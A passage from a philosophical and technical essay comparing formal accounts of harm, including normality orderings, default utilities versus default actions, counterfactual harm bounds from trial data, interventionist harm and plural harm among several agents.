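Many readers will worry that this makes causation subjective and dependent on values. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that a model's equations are objective once someone has chosen suitable variables, and that only the later judgment about *the* cause draws on norms. They think norms belong in that judgment because its purpose is to assign responsibility. A reviewer of Halpern's book *Actual Causality* for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science finds that the discussion of normality compromises Halpern's basic idea. The worry is more serious for a feasibility check than for causation, because "She could have saved him" sounds like a factual claim, and the person accused will want to know if it rests on a rule that somebody else broke. Halpern thinks the ordering is subjective and that lawyers can argue over it. Halpern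 and Hitchcock add that a lawyer would have to give reasons for an ordering, which at least makes the argument public.

The ordering can be used to choose the allowed variations by letting V contain the contexts that lead to worlds at least as normal as the actual one. The actual context has one loyal soldier and a spy. Two loyal soldiers would be more normal and two spies less normal, so V contains the actual context and the one with two loyal soldiers.

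The formula still goes wrong, though. Suppose the officer said nothing and the man died. With two loyal soldiers, saying nothing would have left him alive, so the default counts against the officer even though the alternative that reaches it is exactly what he did. The change in the soldiers has done all the work. To prevent this, the alternative has to beat the actual action x within the same context:

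U(x, c′) < d ≤ U(x′, c′).

The officer's silence now passes. Silence would have killed the man and the order would have saved him only with two spies, and V excludes that context. If the officer gives the order and the loyal soldier obeys, the order fails, because with two loyal soldiers it would have killed a man whom silence would have spared. Most people want these two verdicts, but neither the simple comparison nor AC2 could give both.

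### A default taken from the most normal worlds

The same ordering can supply the default utility, d. Lang (2026), in *Causality, Harm, and Elections*, describes a 2025 manuscript by Halpern and Spencer van Koevering, *Causality, Normality, and Harm*, in which d is the affected person's utility in whichever of the most normal worlds is worst for them. Lang mentions no feasibility condition.

The rule works well for tips. If worlds in which diners leave 15, 18 and 20 percent are all among the most normal, the default is 15 percent, and a diner who leaves that much harms nobody by not leaving more. The rule also replaces the unexplained choice of d with an ordering of worlds by normality, which the parties can discuss. But anyone who suspected that d could be set at will may now suspect the same of the ordering.

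Lang's objection uses the 2000 US presidential election. Bush beat Gore by 271 electoral votes to 266, and Florida's 25 decided the result. Bush won the state by 537 votes, while Ralph Nader, whose supporters mostly preferred Gore to Bush, received about 97,000 there. If Gore would have won without Nader in the race, and a Gore victory is the default, then Nader's decision to run harmed Gore, Gore's supporters and most of Nader's own supporters. Lang calls the harm to Nader's supporters *backfire harm*.

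Gore would have won with a net gain of about 0.6 percent of Nader's Florida voters. But nobody knows what would have happened without Nader in the race, since some of those voters would have stayed at home and the whole campaign might have gone differently. Lang therefore supposes that a Gore victory and a Bush victory are both among the most normal outcomes. A Bush victory is the worse of the two for a Gore supporter, so it becomes the default. Since Bush did win, the outcome is no worse than the default, and by this standard Nader harmed nobody. Lang finds this conclusion unacceptable, because any reasonable Gore supporter would have preferred an open contest to a certain defeat.

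He is right, and the tipping case suggests why the rule fails here. Several tips count as most normal because a range is customary, and it is fair to judge a diner by the bottom of that range. But the election has two most normal results because nobody knows how the voters would have behaved. If a Gore victory is worth 1 to a supporter and a Bush victory 0, and Gore would have had an 80 percent chance of winning without Nader, then Nader's candidacy lowered that supporter's expected value by 0.8. Setting the default by the worst case counts this loss as zero.

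The feasibility formula errs in the opposite direction. If V contains one context in which Gore wins without Nader, a Gore victory counts as reachable, however unlikely that context is. Weighing the contexts by their probability would be better here too. Lang thinks the solution probably lies in Sander Beckers's recent work on causal models whose equations allow more than one result.

Lang's second case shows what normality adds. In the 2002 French presidential election, nearly everyone expected the conservative Jacques Chirac and the socialist Lionel Jospin to reach the second round. Polls had predicted this, and every second round since 1974 had matched a socialist against a candidate of the right. Instead, the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen came second with 16.86 percent and Jospin third with 16.18. Chirac then easily won the second round. Several other left and centre candidates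 had taken votes from Jospin.

| Candidate | First-round vote | Share of those voters that would have closed Jospin's gap of 0.68 points |
|---|---|---|
| Bayrou | 6.84% | 10% |
| Chevènement | 5.33% | 13% |
| Mamère | 5.25% | 13% |
| Hue | 3.37% | 20% |
| Taubira | 2.32% | 29% |

According to Lang, people think that Jospin would have reached the second round if any one of the five had stayed out. A simple counterfactual test therefore counts all five candidacies, and Le Pen's, as causes of his elimination. Yet most people blamed Christiane Taubira, even though Jospin would have needed a larger share of her voters than of any of the others'. Lang explains this by normality. There was bound to be an ecologist candidate, so if Mamère had not run, someone else from his movement would have. Taubira's small party usually supported the socialist, and her programme was close to Jospin's, so her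 candidacy was unusual and people could most easily imagine her not running.

To decide whom Taubira harmed, Lang counts the finalists as part of the outcome. The most normal outcomes are a final between Chirac and Jospin that either man wins. For Jospin's supporters, the cautious default is the worse of these, a win for Chirac. The actual outcome was worse than that for most of them, because Jospin didn't reach the final. (Lang writes that the default is "much lower" than the actual utility, but his conclusion requires it to be higher.) So even with the cautious default, Taubira's candidacy harmed Jospin's supporters and most of her own.

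Nader and Taubira could each have stayed out of the race, so neither election is a hard test of feasibility. The surgery case is a harder test, and there the rule for setting the default causes a problem. The default d is the lowest utility the affected person has in any of the most normal worlds, so the person has at least d in all of them. If V contains the contexts of those worlds, some context in V always reaches the default, provided the agent could have done what they do in that context. In the most normal worlds, the surgical patient is healthy and the surgeon leaves her alone, which any surgeon can do, so full health counts as reachable. If the default comes from a normality ordering, the feasibility check needs a narrower set of contexts, or it will rule nothing out.

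### The cannonball and the stationary car

Requiring the alternative to beat the actual action in the same context might seem to supply the missing limit. The table tests this on five cases. In each, the second column names a background fact that the variation changes, and the default is 1. (The 0.9 for operating on a healthy patient stands for a scar and some pain. In the last case, Veronica could have run for a lifebelt that should have been on its post by the river, but somebody had taken it.)

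| Event or action | Fact changed | Actual utility | Alternative, actual context | Same event or action, fact changed | Alternative, fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The heart attack | No cannonball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The drone's bombing | No planned attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steering into the fence | No stationary car | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The incurable patient's operation | No disease | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
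| Pulling Betty out by the arm | Lifebelt in place | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Removing the cannonball makes Batman's survival reachable, which is the result we wanted. Removing the stationary car likewise makes an outcome where Bob is uninjured reachable, so a swerve that saved him from something worse counts as harm. In every row, the default is reachable in the last column but not in the one before it.

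Flaming cannonballs and cars standing still on a highway are both rare, so a world without either is more normal than the actual one, and normality can't separate the two cases. The problem affects protective actions generally. People usually need rescue or treatment because something abnormal has happened, so a rule that favours more normal contexts will remove the danger that justified the rescue. The prescriptive sense of "normal" has a further disadvantage. A riverbank with a lifebelt is more normal in this sense than one without, but if we assume one in the check, Veronica is held responsible for the consequences of its theft.

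One could instead use the ordering to limit which facts AC2 may hold fixed. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) does this in an example where someone flips a switch and a train reaches its destination by the right-hand track, though the left-hand track would have taken it there too. If we set the switch to the left but hold fixed that the train is not on the left-hand track, the train never arrives, and flipping the switch seems to have caused its arrival. But a train that stays off the track the switch directs it to is less normal than what actually happened, so the ordering excludes that comparison. Halpern and Pass likewise want the combination of the changed action and the fixed facts not to be abnormal, and they are still exploring how to build this into their definition.

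This limit seems to remove the finding of harm in both cases. It would be extremely abnormal for a flaming cannonball to hit a living man and leave him unhurt. It would also be odd for a car to carry on towards a stationary car and not hit it, but less so, since the other driver might move off in time. If the limit distinguishes the two cases at all, it gives a stronger reason to reject the finding in the cannonball case, which is the one we wanted to keep.

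A more promising difference is that Bob's car steered because of the stationary car, while the heart attack had nothing to do with the cannonball. A rule against variations that remove the reason for the action would excuse Bob's car and the surgeon, but it would also excuse some agents who do cause harm. Suppose a gunman sees a rival taking aim at his enemy and shoots the enemy first because he wants the satisfaction of killing him himself. Without the rival, he would have gone home. The rule would forbid us to remove the rival, and since the enemy was about to die anyway, it would imply that the gunman did him no harm. The rule may even excuse the drone. In Beckers and colleagues' version of the example, the drone acts for the refugees' sake, so the rebels' planned attack may well have been its reason for bombing. If so, it would not have bombed without that plan.

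The columns for the actual context distinguish the cases better. Bob, the patient and Betty were all better off than they would have been under the alternative, while Batman, the refugees and the gunman's victim were not. So the check can permit a change in the background only for alternatives that satisfy clause H3, that is, those that would have been no worse in the actual context.

This does what normality could not, and it also handles the parent's choice between two children. The two options tie in the actual context, but without the threat both children live whichever one the parent names, so naming the first child makes no difference to the parent. The ordering is still useful, because H3 alone would let us assume that both of the officer's soldiers were spies.

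However, the combined check can overstate a loss. The careless surgeon's patient died, but she would also have died without the operation, so not operating would have been no worse. If the background is varied so that she has no disease, not operating leaves her in full health. The check then implies that the surgeon deprived her of a healthy life, when he actually deprived her of a period of relief. To avoid this, the check should start with the actual context and vary the background only if no available action there would have left the person better off. A careful operation would have left the patient at 0.4, so the check would not vary the background in her case.

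This does not settle the case of a patient whom no operation could help. If a blunder kills her a week before the disease would have, the check implies that the surgeon deprived her of full health, by the same reasoning that makes the drone responsible for the refugees' deaths. Many people would say that he deprived her of only a week of life, but they may find it harder to say that the drone deprived the refugees of only an hour. A normality ordering does not explain the difference, since fatal diseases and massacres are both abnormal.

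### What people treat as possible

A court or review panel will rarely write down the set V. Its members will imagine how things might have gone. Halpern and Hitchcock rely on a finding from Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory (1986). When people imagine how an event could have been avoided, they tend to change something exceptional in the chain that led to it rather than something routine.

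In a study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people read about a Mr Jones, who died when a truck hit his car at a junction. In one version he had driven home by an unusual route, and in another he had left work earlier than usual. When asked how his family might finish the thought "if only", people tended to pick the unusual detail. Yet Mr Jones had no reason to think his usual route was safer. People who imagine alternatives this way will judge a death more avoidable after an unusual treatment than after a routine one, even if both carried the same risk and the doctor could have chosen either.

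Moral judgment has a similar effect. Halpern and Hitchcock cite work by Alicke, who found that people more readily call someone the cause of a bad outcome if they think badly of that person. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong found the same when people consider the action morally wrong. Researchers still disagree about how much rules matter compared with frequency, and about whether people compare an action with what that individual usually does or with what most people do.

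In some newer psychological models, people imagine alternatives in proportion to how normal they seem. Quillien, Icard and De Brigard discuss a case in which Mike knocks over a bottle and Peter stops Jack from catching it. The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, but most people consider Mike more of a cause. In the formula, such a model would give each context a weight instead of placing it inside or outside V, which would also avoid the problem with the nurse's code.

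Other experiments concern the list of actions. *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) tested whether people have an automatic sense of what is possible that differs from their considered view. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, judged whether someone facing a problem could solve it in various ways. Some solutions were ordinary, such as taking a taxi, and others were immoral or irrational. Some participants had to answer quickly, while others had time to reflect.

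Phillips's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible* (TheScienceBreaker) reports that time pressure made no real difference to ordinary actions, which people called possible either way. People rarely called immoral or irrational solutions impossible when they had time to reflect, but did so almost 40 percent of the time when they had to answer quickly. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that people want to be practical rather than perfectly accurate, so they dismiss what they shouldn't do and consider only options worth their time.

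*The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, used the same method to test whether the effect follows the rules of war, which permit killing combatants. The effect varied with how immoral the act was (killing a person versus torturing a child, for example), but the setting of war did not change it in the way the researchers had expected. This one unexpected result is weak evidence that the quick response reflects a general sense of wrongness more than the rules in force.

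Even under time pressure, most answers in the original study treated the immoral solutions as possible, and most of the answers that called them impossible disappeared when people had time to reflect. The effect therefore counts against hasty checks more than against checks in general. It matters most when the best option involved breaking a rule. If the nurse could have smashed the glass front of the medicine cabinet, a colleague who answers at once may say there was no way to reach the antidote. With more time, the colleague would probably agree that the nurse could have broken the glass, and might then ask whether anyone had told her she was allowed to.

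## Using a default action instead of a default outcome

Deciding which background facts to vary is necessary only because a default outcome may be unachievable, and starting from an action avoids much of that work. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson compare what the agent did with one specified alternative, the *default action*, and ask how much better off the affected person would have been if the agent had taken it. The default action might be giving a placebo instead of a drug, or following standard clinical practice instead of operating negligently.

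If the default action in the surgery case is not to operate, the surgeon did not harm the patient, who would have died without the operation. This comparison doesn't involve full health, so nobody has to show that full health was unattainable.

Richens and colleagues also give a harder version of the case of the officer and his two soldiers. A soldier is drowning, and his officer has a duty to help him. One enemy marksman will shoot the soldier if the officer swims out, and another will shoot him if the officer stays on the bank. The officer stays, and the second marksman kills the soldier. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer harmed him, because the soldier would have survived if the officer had attempted the rescue and the first marksman had held his fire, as he actually did. If the officer's choice is instead compared with a default action of attempting the rescue, he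 did no harm, because the soldier would have died anyway.

The benchmark is always something the agent can do, as long as the default action is available. If a hospital's default is for two people to read every scan, but it doesn't have the staff, the benchmark is as unreachable as the surgical patient's full health. The parties can still argue about which available action should be the default. If they choose the better surgical technique instead of no operation, the surgeon did harm the patient.

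### The measure

Let x be what the agent did, o the actual outcome and x₀ the default action. The harm is

h = Σ P(o* | x, o) × max(0, u(o*) − u(o))

The sum covers every outcome o* that x₀ might have led to. P(o* | x, o) is the probability that x₀ would have led to o*, given what the agent did and what happened. The harm is how much better off the default action would have left the person, on average, counting cases where they would have been no better off as 0. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. The expected harm of an action is the average of h over its possible outcomes.

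Beckers and colleagues borrowed the example of Treatment 1 and Treatment 2 from this paper. Either treatment raises survival from 50 to 80 percent. Richens and colleagues assume that half of patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40 percent do not respond to Treatment 1, and 20 percent are fatally allergic to Treatment 2, and that these three traits are independent.

Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default action be no treatment. The patients who die after Treatment 1 would have died without it, so Treatment 1's expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills the allergic patients, half of whom would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Richens and colleagues think this difference explains why doctors would prefer Treatment 1. If the default is instead survival and all three options are on the list, both treatments harm 16 percent of patients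 under the measure in *Quantifying Harm*.

The expected benefit is 0.3 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 for Treatment 2. Subtracting the expected harm gives 0.3 in both cases, which is also the gain in survival over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default action. Someone who maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To give harm more weight, Richens and colleagues replace the utility u with u − λh, where λ > 0 measures the decision-maker's aversion to harm.

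Penalizing harm is different from avoiding risk. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take about $100. An AI system that manages the investment can multiply the stake, cancel it and return her $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. A system that penalizes variance never makes the trade, because the trade doesn't change the variance, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is strong enough. A system that penalizes harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default action, makes the trade once λ is large enough, because the trade can't leave Alice worse off than the default would.

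"Counterfactual Harm" also applies the measure to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a dose of zero as the default action. Setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. In the model, a dose below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90 percent while giving up only 2 percent of the improvement in symptoms. The harm figures depend on an assumption about how each patient would have fared without the drug.

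### The allergic reaction

Under this measure, an agent who takes the default action never does harm. Beckers and colleagues object to this with an example. A doctor prescribes a standard, very reliable drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original complaint. They think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. But the most obvious default action is to prescribe the standard drug, so the measure compares the prescription with itself and gives a harm of 0.

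Suppose the patient's utility would have been 0.8 without the drug and is 0.3 after the reaction. If the default utility is 0.8 or more, Beckers and colleagues' definition gives a harm of 0.5. It can do so because the default utility need not match the result of any standard action.

Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a baseline, and choosing it doesn't imply that the action is right or harmless. When the prescription is the default, their measure compares it with itself, so it trivially finds no harm. To find out whether the drug hurt the patient, one should use no treatment as the default, which gives a harm of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If a doctor neglected to treat a patient, the natural baseline is the treatment that the guidelines called for. Richens and colleagues compare this to asking whether a drug is effective, which can't be answered without specifying whether the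 comparison is with a placebo or another drug.

Beckers and colleagues argue that there is little point in calling an action the default if any action can serve as one. They object that Richens and colleagues give no rule for choosing it, saying only that the context of a question implies the right comparison.

It is fair to complain that there is no general recipe for choosing the default action, but Beckers and colleagues give none for the default utility either. The lack of a recipe seems easier to accept for the default action, because each answer comes with an explicit comparison. The prescription left the patient 0.5 worse off than no treatment would have, and no worse off than standard care would have. Both statements are true, but the patient will care about the first and a medical board more about the second.

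### The robbery

The two accounts disagree more deeply about a variation on the golf clubs case, which Richens and colleagues devised and Beckers and colleagues retell with Batman and Robin. Batman has no obligation to give Robin his golf clubs and decides to keep them. He does not know that Eve is planning to rob Robin, which she would not dare to do if Robin were holding a club. Eve robs Robin.

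Let Robin's utility be 0.5 if he has no clubs and nobody robs him, 0.6 if he has the clubs, and 0.2 after the robbery. The natural default utility is 0.5, the same as when no robber was involved. The actual outcome is below that, and giving Robin the clubs would have led to 0.6, so Batman counts as having harmed him by min(0.5, 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.3. Richens and colleagues think this is plainly wrong, since Batman only failed to benefit Robin. They point out that lowering the default utility to 0.2 would avoid this result but would also imply that Eve's robbery did no harm. Default actions give each person a separate baseline. Batman's is to keep the clubs, so he did no harm, while Eve's is to leave Robin alone, so she harmed him by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

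Beckers and colleagues accept the verdict that Batman harmed Robin. They argue that causing Robin to be robbed is very different from causing him to have no golf clubs, and that calling it harm does not mean Batman is to blame.

A feasibility check does not clear Batman of harming Robin, because he could easily have handed over the clubs, and Robin would then have been safe. But the same is true of every neighbour who owns a golf club and might have lent it to Robin that day. If all of them harmed him, the word "harm" has lost most of its ordinary use. The disagreement seems to arise because a default utility represents what *Robin* could expect, which was not to be robbed, while a default action represents what *Batman* was supposed to do, and nobody expected him to prevent a robbery.

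### Is harm a moral notion?

Beckers and colleagues argue that Richens and colleagues repeatedly confuse harm with blame. They point out that calling a forest fire harmful involves no moral judgment, so either harm is morally neutral for human actions too, or human actions and natural events need separate definitions of harm. Richens and colleagues can apply their formula to a fire, but they cannot use obligations to choose the default, because a fire has none.

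This is a good argument about the formula, but a weaker one about the default. The absence of a fire is an obvious baseline for judging a fire, but it is hard to choose a baseline for a person who could have helped in many ways without some view about duties. Richens and colleagues apply such a view to a passer-by who has no duty of care and leaves a patient to die. They say he failed to benefit the patient, though this failure may be reprehensible. A default utility based on what Robin was entitled to expect involves a similar judgment.

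The two sides also disagree about a case in which Alice steals money from Bob and his colleague Eve repays him, so that he ends up with as much as he had before. For Beckers and colleagues, the theft did no harm if the default is for Bob to have his original amount. Richens and colleagues insist that stealing is harmful whether or not someone makes up the loss. Beckers and colleagues think this makes sense only if harm is a moral notion, but there is also a morally neutral reason to agree with it. Bob had less money between the theft and the repayment, and he might have needed what was stolen.

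The basic measure does not show this harm, because Bob would have ended up with the same amount without the theft. Richens and colleagues therefore use a second measure, *path-specific harm*, which counts only some of the routes by which an action affects the outcome. If Alice stole Bob's only $1 and Eve gave him $1, they remove the theft but keep Eve's gift. Bob then has $2 instead of $1, so the theft harmed him by $1. They treat preemption the same way. If Alice robs Bob just before another thief would have, they remove her robbery but still assume that the other thief does nothing.

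This gives up the main advantage of a default action. Alice could have refrained from stealing, but that would not have left Bob with $2, because Eve would have had nothing to repay. The default action is available, but it would not produce the outcome used as the benchmark. The same problem arises with the facts that AC2 holds fixed.

Richens and colleagues decide case by case whether to use the second measure. They use it for a thief who takes $1 from Bob before a rival can take $2, but not for someone who shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death. The equations are the same in both cases, but they treat the shooting differently because its purpose was to prevent the torture. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller another way to tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way of choosing the routes. Their objection is right, although their own definition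 lets the modeller search through every set of fixed facts.

### When nobody knows whether the alternative would have worked

Both definitions assume that we can work out how the person would have fared under the alternative. For a single patient this is rarely possible, because she either takes the drug or doesn't, and we see only the outcome of that choice. A trial avoids the problem for averages by giving the drug to one randomly chosen group and withholding it from another. It shows how often people recover with the drug and how often without it, but never both results for the same person. Even a perfect trial with a million patients therefore doesn't show the *joint distribution*, meaning how often each pair of results occurs together.

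Suppose that 60 percent of patients recover untreated and 50 percent recover with treatment. Let r be the percentage who would recover either way. Treatment then harms 60 − r percent, who would recover only without it, and helps 50 − r percent, who would recover only with it. Since only 50 percent recover with treatment, r can't exceed 50. It also can't be less than 10, because 60 and 50 add up to 110, so the two sets of people must overlap by at least 10. Treatment therefore harms between 10 and 50 percent of patients.

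| Group | Least harm | Independent results | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Recover only untreated (harmed) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Recover only with treatment (helped) | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Recover neither way | 40% | 20% | 0% |

Every column fits the trial results exactly. In the first, the treatment helps no one and harms a few patients, while in the last it helps some and harms all the others. In general, if p₀ is the recovery rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it, the share harmed is at least p₀ − p₁ (or 0 if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁.

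A patient who took the treatment and did not recover belongs to the second or the fourth group. The chance that she would have recovered untreated is between 10/50 and 50/50, or 20 and 100 percent. So the trial alone can't show whether the treatment more likely than not prevented her recovery, which is the kind of question a court may ask.

The same limits apply to the two treatments that Richens and colleagues compare. If 50 percent of patients survive untreated and 80 percent survive with either treatment, each treatment could harm anywhere from 0 to 20 percent of patients. The figures of 0 and 0.1 come from what Richens and colleagues stipulated about robustness and allergy. They acknowledge that calculating these figures requires knowing the causal model, not just the outcome statistics.

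Other data can sometimes narrow the range. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, explain a method that Jin Tian and Judea Pearl published in 2000, which adds records of people who chose their own treatment. Suppose that 75 percent of these people recover and that they come from the same population as the trial's patients. Treating everyone would lower the recovery rate from 75 to 50 percent. Only people who recover untreated but not with treatment could lose their recovery in that change, so they must make up at least 25 percent of the population. This raises the lower limit from 10 to 25 percent.

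### Harm as a guide to choosing treatments

Sarvet and Stensrud contrast counterfactual harm with *interventionist harm*. A treatment does interventionist harm if its expected utility is lower than that of no treatment for patients with the same relevant features, meaning the features for which doctors know which option is better on average. If 50 percent of patients recover with treatment and 60 percent recover without it, and doctors have no other information, the treatment is harmful in this sense. Reaching that conclusion doesn't require knowing the joint distribution. If the rates were equal, there would be no interventionist harm, although treatment might still make some patients worse off and others better off. Sarvet and Stensrud think this definition is closer to how modern medicine works, since a doctor who chooses either of two equally good treatments has met the standard of care.

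They warn that, in general, "more people will die" when policymakers give extra weight to counterfactual harm. For example, a treatment might save 20 patients in every hundred and kill 15 who would otherwise have lived, raising survival from 60 to 65 percent. A policymaker who counts each of those 15 deaths as equal to two lives saved gets a total of 20 − 30 = −10 and withholds the treatment. As a result, five more patients in every hundred die.

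A defender can answer that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, a principle many doctors hold, and that upholding it justifies the extra deaths. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that nobody can observe which patients belong to which group, so no one could check afterwards whether the policy had achieved its purpose. They say they promote neither approach, but they quote Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

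These criticisms are persuasive about choosing treatments but less so about judging what happened. By the interventionist definition, a doctor who gives the treatment with the 50 percent recovery rate harms even the patients who recover, which is a reasonable criticism of her decision. But the family of a patient who died will want to know whether he would have lived without the treatment. Answering that requires a counterfactual, even if the best available answer is a range.

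### Three treatments for tuberculosis

When there are more than two options, counting the people harmed can also produce a circular ranking. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show this with an invented example about latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They rank six outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

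| Option | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1), for 1/6 of patients | Latent tuberculosis (4), for 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), for 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), for 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), for 1/6 |

Strong antibiotics leave between half and two-thirds of patients better off than no treatment would. The half who are cured do better than they could have done untreated. The other half do worse, except for any who would have died untreated, who make up at most one-sixth of all patients. Weak antibiotics likewise leave between half and two-thirds of patients better off than strong ones would. A doctor who always switches when at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and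 then to weak ones. But between two-thirds and five-sixths of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

If each outcome's utility is its rank, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so none does interventionist harm compared with another. Other utilities would favour one option, but the ranking could not be circular, because each option has a single expected utility. Sawant and Stensrud trace the problem to counting small and large differences alike. A patient who escapes death and a patient who avoids nausea each count as one patient better off. They admit they built the example to show the effect as clearly as possible.

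The circle in the example is a problem for rules that minimize the *number* of people harmed, but not for the measure in *Counterfactual harm*, which takes account of how much each person loses. Suppose a doctor starts with one treatment as the default action and switches only if another has a higher expected value of u − λh. The default does no harm compared with itself, and h is never negative, so every switch must raise expected utility, and a series of switches cannot lead back to the first treatment.

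### Recent work

Researchers still use counterfactual harm in decision rules, and the more careful ones state their assumptions. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) study multi-step decisions, such as a course of treatment. Their method penalizes the *harm rate*, the proportion of people who do worse than they would have with a reference action. In their opening example with four patients, operating at both of two stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but on average harms half of the patients compared with medication. Operating only at the first stage gives 29 and halves the harm rate.

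To estimate the harm rate from real data, Li and colleagues have to assume a correlation ρ between each person's results under the two actions, which no one can estimate from data. For example, if results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 under each action, and the chosen action is better by 1 on average, their formula gives a harm rate of about 36 percent for ρ = 0 but 13 percent for ρ = 0.9. They recommend trying a range of values to see whether the conclusion changes.

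In other settings, a plausible assumption about people's behaviour can replace the unknown correlation. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) considers software that gives an expert a short list of possible answers and requires the expert to choose from it. The software does harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. The paper assumes that shortening a list never makes an expert miss a right answer that is still on it. The software then does harm only when it leaves out a right answer that the expert would have found alone, so researchers can use experts' unaided answers to measure the harm before anyone uses the software.

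Nobody can verify that assumption for individual experts, because it compares two answers the same person would give to the same question. Straitouri and colleagues also use a weaker version, about experts' average success, which experiments can test but which gives only upper and lower limits on the harm. In data from two studies of human predictions, they found a trade-off between accuracy and avoiding harm, so a hospital that wanted the most accurate diagnoses might have to accept that some patients would have done better with an unaided doctor.

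## Harm that several people could only have avoided together

These measures all compare what one agent did with something else that agent could have done. When two people act at once, that comparison may show no harm even though someone has died. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) discusses the standard case, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. X and Y independently shoot Z at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him.

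Let X and Y be 1 if the man with that name shoots and 0 if he does not, and let D = max(X, Y), where D is 1 if Z dies. Z's utility is 1 if he lives and 0 if he dies, and the default is 1. Both men shot, but if either had not, the other's bullet would still have killed Z. Neither man could have reached the default alone, so under a feasibility check applied to each man separately, neither counts as having harmed Z.

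Holding facts fixed doesn't help here as it did with Suzy and Billy, because AC2 lets us hold a variable only at its actual value, and both bullets actually hit Z. Oddly, if X's bullet had arrived a second before Y's, X would have caused the death and harmed Z, but because the bullets arrived together, neither man did.

Yet each man could have held his fire, and Z would have lived if both had. We can call an outcome *jointly feasible* if it would have resulted from some combination of actions, each available to the person taking it. For two agents, the default is jointly feasible if U(x′, y′) ≥ d for some action x′ available to X and some action y′ available to Y. Z's survival passes this test, but the test doesn't determine what we should say about X or Y individually.

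### Harm by the pair

Parfit answered in 1984 that X and Y *together* harm Z, because Z would have lived if both had acted differently. Jedenheim Edling explains in *A new principle of plural harm* (2021) that Parfit had to restrict this claim because, if Fred Astaire was dancing nearby, Z would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group of which this is true. In 2015, Neil Feit developed the idea into an account of *plural harm*, which applies to events of any kind. Carlson and colleagues compare such harm to pearls that together form a circle, though no single pearl does.

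The definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* gives the same verdict. Firing both shots rather than neither caused Z to be dead rather than alive. AC3 excludes Astaire's dance from the cause as superfluous, but it keeps both shots because changing only one would not have saved Z. The pair of shots therefore harmed Z by min(1, 1) − 0 = 1. Beckers and colleagues call each shot *part of a cause*.

On this view, neither shooter, X or Y, harmed Z, and each only belongs to a pair that did. Someone can belong to such a pair even if his own act helped. In a case that Jedenheim Edling adapts from Frank Jackson, X and Y each press a button, and a third person feels terrible pain. If only one of them had pressed, the pain would have been much worse, and if neither had, there would have been none. The table, whose utilities are only illustrative, adds a third case, from Carlson and colleagues, in which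 X and Y inject someone with substances that are harmless alone but deadly when mixed.

| Case | Both act | Only X acts | Only Y acts | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two buttons | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Two injections | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, X and Y could each have saved the victim alone, so each of them harmed him. Carlson and colleagues think this is also the clearest case of two people harming someone together. They object that the smallest-group rule implies otherwise, because either person alone is already a small enough group. Jedenheim Edling suspects that people who share their view are confusing the pair with its members. The dispute matters little for a feasibility check, because each person had a better alternative without the group's help.

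Immerman gives a version of the two-button case in which one killer drugs a witness and his partner stabs the man to death. If the witness had not been drugged, he would have been conscious during the stabbing. If he had not been stabbed, he would have woken in agony and died hours later. Immerman says that the two actions together harmed the witness, but he leaves open whether each action did and how to divide the harm between the killers.

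Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, argues that the pair does no harm either. In his example, a journal rejects a paper if either of its two reviewers dislikes it. Both dislike his, and each would have rejected it whatever the other did. So if they had not *both* rejected it, one of them still would have, and he would have been no better off. He thinks that if a single rejection is harmless because it makes no difference, the two together are harmless for the same reason.

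The reply is that "if they had not both rejected it" can mean that at least one reviewer accepted the paper or that both did. Petersson sees the ambiguity but holds that in this story the first meaning is the right one. That would be correct if we had to look for the nearest possible world, but under H2 the accuser has to name the alternative. Firing two shots rather than one made no difference to Z. The accusation is that firing two rather than none killed him. Anyone who accepts this reply must also accept that harm can be measured against a situation that would not have come about.

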